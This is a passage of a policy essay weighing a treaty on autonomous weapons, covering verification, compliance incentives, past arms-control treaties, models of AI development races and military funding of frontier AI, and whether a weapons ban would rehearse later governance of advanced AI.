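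This would reveal far less than opening every drone to inspectors. But the fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the record afterwards, not that the record was true. An army could also leave an illegal attack out of the records, and they would not show whether its drones had an autonomous mode that it had not yet used.

A valid record might also show very little human control. A reader of Aguirre's essay objected that someone in an office could press "confirm" every time without understanding what the machine was doing. The recorded times would reveal the worst cases, such as an operator who approved 60 targets in a minute, but a treaty would have to set a minimum time for each approval.

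States could instead limit hardware that inspectors and satellites can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. But a ban on all small armed drones would include remotely operated ones. Ukraine's drone units report causing more than 10,000 Russian casualties a month, mostly with remotely operated drones, and no army in that position would give them up to make a ban on autonomous drones easier to check.

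Scharre and Lamberth also discuss controls on advanced computer chips, which few companies can make. These controls might help with AI systems that need large data centres, but they would do little about slaughterbots, which Aguirre expects to run on smartphone parts.

Some rules could apply to what a weapon visibly does. Rivals might agree on how close armed uncrewed ships may come to other vessels, and each could easily use its own radar to check whether the other complied. An owner could still change the ships' behaviour with a software update, so compliance in peacetime would not guarantee compliance in a crisis, but the other side would see a violation on its radar.

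Inspectors could also investigate after a suspicious attack. They would need to reach the site, which may be behind enemy lines, and recover software from a weapon that may have exploded. Sarin leaves chemical traces, but a wrecked drone may contain no evidence of whether a person chose its target. Six years after the alleged Kargu-2 attack in Libya, nobody has publicly established whether it was autonomous.

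Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that routine inspections and national intelligence would together reveal any cheating large enough to threaten a rival, so no member would think the uncertain military benefit worth the risk. This is plausible for factories that build specialised autonomous weapons, and for programmes so large that someone is likely to talk. It is less convincing for a large fleet of lawful remotely operated drones that needs only new software to become autonomous.

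### When each side prefers to comply

Whether imperfect checking is good enough depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Suppose two rivals, A and B, have signed a ban. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and *T* is the payoff for cheating while the other side complies.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| A cheats | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *T* is 2, each side does best to comply as long as the other does, so joint restraint is stable. It still requires some trust, because A does better to cheat if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will cheat.

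If *T* is 4, each side would rather cheat whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Checking can change this. Suppose B has a probability *p* of detecting A's cheating in time to arm as well, which reduces A's payoff to 1. A's expected payoff from cheating is then 4 − 3*p*, so A does better to comply if *p* is more than one-third. If secret cheating could win a war and was worth 10, *p* would have to exceed about 78%.

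Sceptics of a ban usually assume a high *T*. Bogosian thought that if AI weapons had trapped states in a race driven by mutual fear, campaigning was unlikely to stop it. Aguirre assumes a low *T*, arguing that arms races are easy to lose but very hard to win because even the side that gets ahead faces a greater danger of war.

Each of them could be right, but about different weapons. A major power that already has artillery and piloted drones might gain little from a secret stock of slaughterbots. But a navy whose drones could still fight after both sides jammed all radio links might win the battle. So the weapons that most threaten crisis stability are also among those states would be most tempted to keep.

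### Whether states ban only weapons they don't need

Scharre and Lamberth's study of earlier agreements partly supports Bogosian. They find that arms control works best when states see a weapon as horrible and not very useful, and when an agreement is clear, easy to obey and possible to check. They find that military value matters most, but they call it too simple to say that states never restrain useful weapons.

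| Weapon | Military value | Checking | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low, because temporary dazzling has a similar effect | None | States have largely kept the ban |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, and dangerous to the user | None | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Chemical weapons | Real, but much lower against protected troops | Inspections | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but a few states broke the ban |
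| Anti-personnel mines | High for defending a long border | Members' own reports | Most members have kept it, but five left |

Blinding lasers are the favorite example of those who support a new protocol, because the CCW parties banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs that year. But armies gave up little, because the ban covers lasers designed to blind permanently and allows those that dazzle temporarily, which can stop a soldier from aiming just as well. A ban on autonomous weapons would be comparable only where remotely operated weapons could do the same job.

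The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how a ban without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the military cause until 1992. American intelligence had suspected a violation but could not prove it. A software update that made a weapon autonomous would be easier to hide than a programme with so many laboratories and staff.

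Chemical weapons are stronger evidence against the claim that states ban only what they don't need. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their vision and breathing and make them shoot less accurately. Most armies have nevertheless given up gas. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international inspection.

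The convention has not stopped every attack. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin again in 2017. The United States has accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation in kind does more than law to restrain armies at war. Bashar al-Assad had no reason to fear such retaliation from Syrian rebels. Nazi Germany murdered prisoners with gas but did not use it against armies that could respond with gas of their own.

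Deterrence of this sort could work for autonomous weapons between two well-armed states. It would protect neither protesters nor a weak rebel group.

States have also limited some of their most valuable weapons. American and Soviet leaders agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences and in 1987 to destroy a class of nuclear missiles. However, only two governments had to agree, and the limits did not last. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

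Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually hold up better in war than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing collapsed because commanders found them impractical. This is a problem for the two-tier approach, which would rely on limits of time, place and target for the weapons it allowed. Militaries can follow such limits more easily in peacetime, when breaking them would not help win a battle.

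### The countries that left the landmine treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty had long been campaigners' model of a ban that changed behaviour without the great powers joining. Its members agreed never to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States never did. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million mines.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led several of Russia's neighbours to reconsider the Mine Ban Treaty. Russian forces laid mines across large areas of Ukraine, which helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that their armed forces needed more freedom to defend NATO's eastern edge, and promised to keep obeying the laws of war. Finland, which has a border of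 about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, announced similar plans two weeks later.

Five parliaments voted by wide margins in 2025 to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Latvia voted in April, Lithuania in May, and Estonia and Finland in June. The Finnish vote was 157 to 18, and the lower house of the Polish parliament voted 413 to 15, also in June. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

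Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when the six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. President Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw in June 2025, and in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Other members objected that the treaty does not allow this. The United States had already agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in November 2024.

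Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty, and its government argued that the ban needed defending. More than 95% of members have remained. The five that left gave notice rather than cheating as the Soviet Union did.

Even so, the withdrawals support Bogosian's main point. These democracies had a good record of keeping the ban, and they gave it up when they thought they might need mines to survive. Countries might be able to abandon a ban on autonomous weapons more quickly. A country that has destroyed its mines needs factories and money to replace them, which gives its neighbours some warning, while a country with a million remotely operated drones might need only new software to make them autonomous.

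Some of the same states are already cautious about restricting autonomous weapons. Creutz notes that Poland, Romania and the Baltic states have abstained on UN resolutions on these weapons, probably to keep their options open against Russia, and that Estonia objects to a treaty.

A treaty could make restraint less one-sided by letting members respond in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on using gas in war but declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. The landmine treaty allows no such reservation, and it forbids members from keeping mines for retaliation. A right to retaliate with autonomous weapons might persuade frontline states to join a ban, but they would then need to keep the weapons in reserve, which would undo a ban on possession.

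### Whether a ban would mainly restrain democracies

In 2019, Bogosian objected as much to campaigns against military AI as to treaties. Public pressure was strongest in Western democracies, which he thought most needed the technology to deter Russia and China. Google had left Project Maven after its employees protested, although people controlled the strikes that used Maven's data. 57 scientists had also called for a boycott of a South Korean university over its military AI research, though the university denied working on autonomous weapons. Bogosian feared that such protests could even make a treaty less likely, because China and Russia would see less need to negotiate if they expected the West to fall behind on its own. He objected less to careful diplomacy toward an agreement that covered everyone.

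Aguirre answers that nobody serious wants one side to disarm alone, and that a treaty exists to bind all its parties. He finds it odd that the United States restricted its own autonomous weapons while opposing a treaty that would restrict other countries'. (American policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them.)

This reply is correct but incomplete, because a treaty binds only the states that join. Under the landmine treaty, Finland and Poland destroyed their stocks, while Russia, which did not join, kept more than 20 million mines by outside estimates. The drafters of a new ban could delay its start until every major military power had ratified it. The 1996 nuclear test ban has a similar rule requiring 44 named countries to ratify it, and it has never entered into force because some have not.

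Even a treaty that everyone joined might restrain democracies more in practice. Journalists, opposition politicians and employees can expose cheating in an open country, but a closed one can silence them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly fits this description. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it but did not leave until 2019.

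There is less evidence that campaigns now hold back American policy. Creutz reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to allow the use of its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The refusal did not change the government's policy, and President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

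### A ban on weapons that target people

Many supporters now want a narrower treaty than a total ban. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the heads of the ICRC and the UN jointly asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that deliberately target people and those whose operators cannot foresee the outcome of using force.

A ban on targeting people is more likely to succeed than a ban on unpredictable weapons, by Scharre and Lamberth's criteria. It is simple to state, and many people find such weapons horrible. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, and a rival cannot observe it from outside. Scharre and Lamberth also advise that early bans should describe a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details, which soon go out of date. For example, governments banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas in 1899, but Germany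 later released gas from canisters on the ground, which the ban's wording did not cover.

A rule based on a weapon's purpose would still leave hard cases. A drone built to attack lorries will kill the driver, and its owner might quickly retrain it to recognise people on foot. A treaty could forbid software that recognises human bodies as targets, but inspectors would have to find that software.

The bigger difficulty is that these weapons may be too useful for some armies to give up. In Ukraine, small drones that attack individual soldiers have become one of the main weapons on both sides. Most have pilots, but radio jamming gives each army a reason to do without pilots. In some cases armies can instead use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which are immune to radio jamming. The better these substitutes work, the less armies would lose under a ban. But a cable limits how far a drone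 can fly and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot.

Frontline states would therefore probably resist even the narrow ban while the war continues. Countries that face no invasion would lose much less by accepting it.

### Secret cheating and an open race

Aguirre distinguishes weapons built by amateurs, or by armies in secret, from those produced in an open arms race, so he thinks a ban would be worthwhile even if some governments cheat. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that governments can cheat in secret on an enormous scale. But other countries did not respond by openly building germ weapons, and no legal export market developed.

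An army that keeps a forbidden weapon secret also cannot hold large exercises with it, train many units to use it or advertise it to buyers. Bogosian argued that armies adopt autonomous weapons only once the weapons are competent. If he is right, a commander should hesitate to rely on an autonomous mode that the army has never tested on a large scale. His second premise therefore weakens his fourth, because the more testing armies demand, the less they gain from secret cheating. However, they could do some of this testing in simulations or in exercises where a pilot appears to be in control.

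The amount of cheating matters too. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons change less when states are already allowed 100. A thousand hidden slaughterbots could be used for a massacre but would hardly alter a war between great powers, whereas a hundred thousand might. A state could hardly conceal specialised production on that scale, but it could openly buy the same number of remotely operated drones and later change their software to make them autonomous.

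An imperfect ban on anti-personnel weapons would mainly limit exports and open manufacture, which terrorists and weaker dictators depend on. It would do less to stop a major power from keeping the option in reserve.

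## Military competition, secrecy and the safety of AI development

A ban that some governments broke in secret could still help if it reduced competition over military AI. Some defenders of a ban fear that autonomous weapons will make AI so important to armies that developers become careless with AI of every kind. A reader of Bogosian's 2017 post argued that as AI's military value grew, states would find it harder to share information and coordinate AI development.

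The argument is that autonomous weapons make AI more valuable in war, so governments that fear falling behind hide their work and rush it. Rushed developers test less, and secrecy prevents them from learning from one another's failures or agreeing on common precautions. Failures of advanced AI could harm everyone, and the damage might be far greater than any caused by the weapons themselves.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) made this case at greater length in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They expected governments that led in AI to protect their lead with export controls, censorship of publications, and limits on researchers' travel and collaboration.

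Bogosian disputed almost every step. He argued that civilian demand drives competition over AI and that armies follow, and he expected military work to raise safety standards. He also thought faster progress would help with dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that armies would keep their own AI secret but expected other research to stay open, and pointed out that navies' secrecy about warship designs does not make cruise liners less safe.

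His most surprising reply was that secrecy can make a race safer. He took this from a mathematical model of competing AI developers.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.

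The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0.

If each team knows only its own capability, it has to guess how strong the other is. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, each sets its safety at half its capability. To see why, suppose the other team follows this rule. Its score is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a team with capability *x* and safety *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is *x*/2. A therefore chooses a safety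 level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.5. A wins by 0.6 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, B knows it is close behind. B gets nothing from A's success, so it would give up all its safety to win, which would raise its score to 1.0. A can match that only by cutting its own safety to 0.2. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 80%.

Knowledge instead reduces the risk when one team is far ahead. If A had 1.8 and B had 0.6, A could take every precaution and still win 0.8 to 0.6, so there would be no risk. If A did not know this, it would choose a safety level of 0.9, leaving a 10% risk.

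The risk, averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Bogosian's claim is therefore right for these numbers, but the model's formulas give a different result for others.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Risk if each team knows only its own capability | Risk if both capabilities are known |
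|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |

In the last row openness is safer. The teams are less hostile, and skill counts for less compared with the advantage a team gains by cutting corners. (In all four rows the risk would be zero if the teams did not even know their own capability.)

The table also shows that enmity can matter more than secrecy. When *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, secrecy lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. Halving enmity instead, while keeping everything open, lowers it to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust and so make agreements harder to reach. If secrecy kept two rivals from becoming less hostile, it could leave them worse off than openness would.

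Secrecy also helps less when more teams compete. With five teams, *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams know one another's capabilities.

### When luck decides the race

The highest score always wins in this model, but real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the model so that a team with a lead of *d* wins with probability

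1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

The parameter *m* measures the decisiveness of the race. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops affecting who wins and the results approach those of the older model.

They found that knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plotted, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, openness is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps a team less, and two teams that know they are close in capability respond by becoming much more careful. Teams that don't know each other's capability adjust more slowly.

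Secrecy makes a race safer only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to be this decisive for technologies that improve on existing ones, but less so when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. AI companies do both kinds of work, so it is hard to say whether secrecy would make their race safer.

The history of nuclear weapons fits the idea that decisiveness increases risk. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take. They then spent heavily to finish it, and carried out the first test even though some of the scientists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere.

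Secrecy did not calm the missile race that followed. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force could not check this, and privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa's hidden nuclear programme supports Bogosian better, because its rivals did not know enough to start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

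One of the model's simplifying assumptions makes its safety estimates too high for AI. The basic version counts only the winner's precautions, but in reality the company or army that comes second also uses its systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues counted the loser's precautions too, both teams took fewer, because each then depended partly on the other's caution. Safety can fall by half if both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capabilities.

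Openness can also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on another model of technology races, shows that a leading state can sometimes avoid a race by sharing some discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. States that hid everything from each other could hardly make such a deal.

### Who pays for frontier AI

These models describe what happens once a race has begun. Whether autonomous weapons drive the AI race depends on who funds and buys AI, and recent evidence mostly supports Bogosian's view.

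Armed forces now have much closer ties to the companies that build the most capable AI than they did in 2017. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to fighting (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In May 2026 eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to put their technology on classified military networks (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*).

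But armies are still behind private companies in AI development. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that requires it to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. An army that led the field would not need to wait for companies to release their models. Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies are driving AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons.

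The contracts are also small by the industry's standards. The four signed in 2025 are worth at most $800 million in total. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that American AI laboratories would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. If they spend $200 billion, the 2025 contracts would equal at most 0.4% of that spending. The Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays under the 2026 agreements, but it would have to pay more than twelve times the value of the 2025 contracts for the military share to reach 5%.

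Military spending looks much larger if it includes drones. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said almost the same sum would pay for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics in contested areas. Much of it would therefore buy and supply machines, and only part would fund AI research.

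Congress may not provide it all. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that a House committee approved only $1 billion for the group and left most of the rest to a separate one-time package of $350 billion, which some senior Republicans doubt can pass. However, Michael has suggested that without the package the Pentagon might favour cheap autonomous weapons over more expensive equipment, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. The weapons are clearly a priority, even though spending on them funds little of the research on the most capable models.

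These figures cover only the United States and leave out secret programmes. In China, civilian and military work are less clearly separated. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a national policy of merging the two, under which major universities have joined weapons programmes. Military demand may therefore matter more there, though they give no figure for the military share of Chinese AI spending.

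### Whether military work makes AI safer

Bogosian's claim about safety standards now looks less convincing. The January 2026 strategy describes military AI as a race and tells commanders that "speed wins". It also instructs them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment normally means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and a new board can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law.

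A government has told its armed forces to take more risk for fear of losing a race, which is direct evidence for one step of the argument that Bogosian rejected. It also weakens the reassurance that Horowitz drew from strict military testing. But an instruction to hurry doesn't prove that soldiers have received unsafe systems. The law requires some testing, and armies still don't want weapons that attack their own troops.

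The Pentagon has also sought models that refuse fewer orders. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that the government released after a lawsuit. OpenAI said the request came from an earlier draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

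Fewer refusals do not always make a model less safe. A medic who asks how to treat a nerve-agent victim needs an answer, and if the model refuses because the question mentions a chemical weapon, the victim could die. Refusals also matter less if people check what the model produces. But the request shows that a military customer can press a developer to loosen its precautions as well as to strengthen them. OpenAI's account, if correct, also shows that a developer can resist such pressure.

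Rules for autonomous weapons face similar pressure. At the Senate hearing, Michael said the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries might do and partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. He said the policy should recognise different levels of risk, so an update could tighten some rules while loosening others.

Any effect on civilian AI is uncertain, because a company could sell the armed forces a special version and leave its ordinary product unchanged. In September 2026 the Pentagon was already introducing frontier models tuned for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Separate versions would limit both the harm to civilian users if military standards fell and the benefit Bogosian hoped for if they rose.

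### What has become secret since 2024

By 2024, the United States was denying visas to some Chinese researchers and restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Writing that year, Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought such measures would do little to stop the spread of autonomous weapons. The computer in the V-Bat, an American military drone, performed about 100 trillion operations a second, far below the export limit of 4,800 trillion. They also cited Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then led China's rocket programme.

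What armies do with AI has since become more secret. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain the 2025 contracts, and the government blacked out large parts of them. The January strategy has classified annexes. In the week of the May 2026 agreements, hundreds of Google employees asked the company to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

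There is less sign of a general turn to secrecy in AI research. The 2026 agreements include Nvidia models that anyone can inspect and modify, and Chinese companies have distributed open models widely abroad, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Companies would also keep their methods secret for commercial reasons even if they had no military customers. Bogosian's comparison with warships and cruise liners therefore holds up fairly well, although military and civilian customers buy AI from the same companies.

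This kind of secrecy probably does not provide the benefit he drew from the racing model, in which a team is safer when it does not know how capable its rival is. AI companies release their models and other people test them, so the United States and China can see roughly where they stand. Michael told the Senate that the United States was six to 12 months ahead, and cited a government evaluation that had found the lead growing, though he may be wrong about the size of the lead. Armies are hiding how they use AI, which makes trust harder but does not hide how close the race is.

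### How much of the race a ban would stop

A ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave most of this competition in place. The January strategy lists seven leading projects. Swarm Forge, which will test new ways of fighting with and against AI, is the most likely to involve autonomous weapons. Agent Network will develop AI for planning campaigns and managing battles, and some of its work on carrying out attacks might also fall under a ban. The other five cover simulation, intelligence, deterrence and office work. One of them, GenAI.mil, is meant to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on it in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

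Several companies have said their technology will not be used for autonomous weapons. OpenAI, for example, said in March 2026 that the armed forces would not use its models to direct such weapons. If these promises hold, a ban would hardly affect those companies' military work. The technologies also differ, since autonomous drones need small programs that run on light, low-power chips, while the race for advanced AI depends on very large models in data centres.

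A ban could still make the race safer if it reduced hostility between rivals. In the older model, if there are two teams, *µ* is 2 and both teams' capabilities are known, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.9 reduces the risk of disaster from about 42% to 38%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure enmity on this scale or say how far a ban would lower it. A treaty that each side suspected the other of breaking might raise enmity.

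Armies could also shift the money they saved to decision-support systems, cyberweapons or other military AI that the ban did not cover. To slow the race directly, governments would have to limit how companies develop and release their most capable models, whether or not an army buys them.

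## Whether a weapons treaty would help later agreements on advanced AI

Governments could limit how companies build their most capable models only if rival powers agreed on the limits, and those powers have little practice in agreeing about AI. Aguirre thinks governing autonomous weapons would give them that practice, and in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* he calls it a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing advanced AI. If he is right, a treaty could be worth having even if it saved few lives directly.

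### What governments would gain from a rehearsal

Aguirre begins with what autonomous weapons and advanced AI have in common. In both cases, competitors have reasons to rush and keep secrets. Both technologies are dangerous at first because they work badly, and later because they work well. Governments will certainly be involved in weapons and probably in advanced AI.

A weapons treaty could help later negotiators in three ways:

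- *A precedent for limits on delegation.* The treaty would establish that people may not hand certain decisions to machines, beginning with the decision to kill. Governments discussing advanced AI could then argue about where to draw the line, having already accepted that they can draw one.
- *Trained people and institutions.* Aguirre doubts that the methods and bodies needed to govern advanced AI will appear quickly. One reader of his essay agreed, expecting AI to require many capable people willing to have difficult conversations with other countries.
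- *Proof that rival armies can agree.* Most bodies that work on AI rules leave out military questions because agreement is easier without them. Aguirre thinks they therefore avoid the conflicts over national power that would dominate the most dangerous kind of AI race.

His point about military questions still holds. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, and the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 cover only non-military uses.

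Governments could gain one of these benefits without the others. For example, failed talks can still train diplomats, and a treaty among small states could set a legal precedent without showing whether rival military powers can agree. An agreement between the United States and China to keep their drone swarms apart would show that rivals can agree, but it would not limit what either side delegates to machines.

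### Whether weapons are the easiest place to start

Aguirre argued in 2020 that autonomous weapons offered military powers their easiest chance to cooperate, because the public disliked the weapons and no strong lobby wanted them. He cited a survey in which 61% of people opposed using such weapons and 22% supported it, and a European poll in which 73% wanted a treaty. He noted that campaigners had commissioned both and that opinions can change easily.

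Bogosian disagreed. He wrote that arms companies might start to lobby for the weapons, and that agreement would become harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. He thought governments would find it easier to coordinate on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wants a treaty on internet connectivity. He wanted governments to show that they could agree on something that matters to armies.

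Bogosian's forecast has held up well. Small drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and the Pentagon now wants to spend heavily on autonomous warfare. Jungherr and colleagues' survey suggests that the public is less hostile than Aguirre assumed, at least when asked about defence.

Aguirre's argument also contains a tension. An agreement is easiest to reach when armies lose little by it, but such an agreement gives little reason to expect them to accept limits on something as valuable as advanced AI. A ban on slaughterbots, which he thinks have little military value to major powers, would therefore be a weak test of whether they would accept such limits. An agreement on autonomous weapons that fight other machines would be a much better test, but much harder to reach.

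### Landmines or biological weapons

Bogosian did not know whether anyone had learned much from the landmine treaty that would help with advanced AI, but he thought the treaty deserved study. Aguirre considered the Biological Weapons Convention a better comparison and said governments had learned something from it about controlling a dangerous technology.

Each of these treaties did help to produce another. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, 21 years after the biological one, and included the inspections that the earlier treaty lacked. The landmine treaty served as a model for a 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. For both landmines and cluster munitions, governments and campaigners moved negotiations out of the CCW, which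 requires consensus, and wrote a treaty without the United States, Russia or China.

These examples support the idea that one treaty can be a rehearsal for another, but in each pair the second treaty covered a similar kind of weapon, and many of the same officials and campaigners could work on it. Moving from autonomous weapons to advanced AI is a bigger step, because a defence ministry can promise not to use a drone it owns, but private companies own the leading AI models and sell them to civilians. Twenty-one years would also be a long time to wait before applying the lessons of a weapons treaty to AI.

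The two comparisons fit different treaties. The landmine treaty is the better guide if campaigners leave the CCW and write a ban without the major military powers. Writing such a ban would train people and set a legal precedent, but it would not show that rival armies can agree. An AI treaty that followed the same model would leave out the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading AI companies.

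The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to what Aguirre wants, because the United States and the Soviet Union both joined. But President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature. The United States has not renounced autonomous weapons.

Aguirre and Bogosian also disagree about whether renunciation should come first. Aguirre thinks people must come to see the weapons as unacceptable before governments will agree to ban them. Bogosian worries that stigma would mainly restrain democracies, and he also argues that a country can use the prospect of building a weapon to get a rival to negotiate only if it is willing to build it. Nixon's decision shows that a country can give up a weapon first and still get a treaty, although the Soviet Union did not comply with that treaty.

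### If advanced AI comes from civilian work

A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site where Aguirre also posted the essay, expected a weapons treaty to improve neither military AI nor advanced AI. The reader thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AI would come from work on science and engineering or on profitable services, and didn't see a treaty about warfare as an obvious way to control such an AI.

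Aguirre accepted that private companies might develop advanced AI while armed forces stayed in the background. In that case, he wrote, work on autonomous weapons would be less relevant, and civilian bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would matter more. He wanted to prepare for several possibilities because nobody knew which would occur.

AI has since developed much more in the way the reader expected. Companies lead its development, and the Pentagon's strategy depends on getting their models soon after release. By Aguirre's reasoning, this makes a weapons treaty less valuable as a rehearsal for later agreements on advanced AI. The rehearsal still has some value, because the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on any joint limits for their companies, and each would ask its armed forces what they stood to lose.

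The technical work would overlap less. Inspectors checking a weapons treaty would need to know whether a small drone can attack without an operator, while those checking a limit on advanced AI would probably count specialised chips and look at how large data centres use them. Sealed digital records might be useful for both, but a team trained on drones would have to learn most of the AI work.

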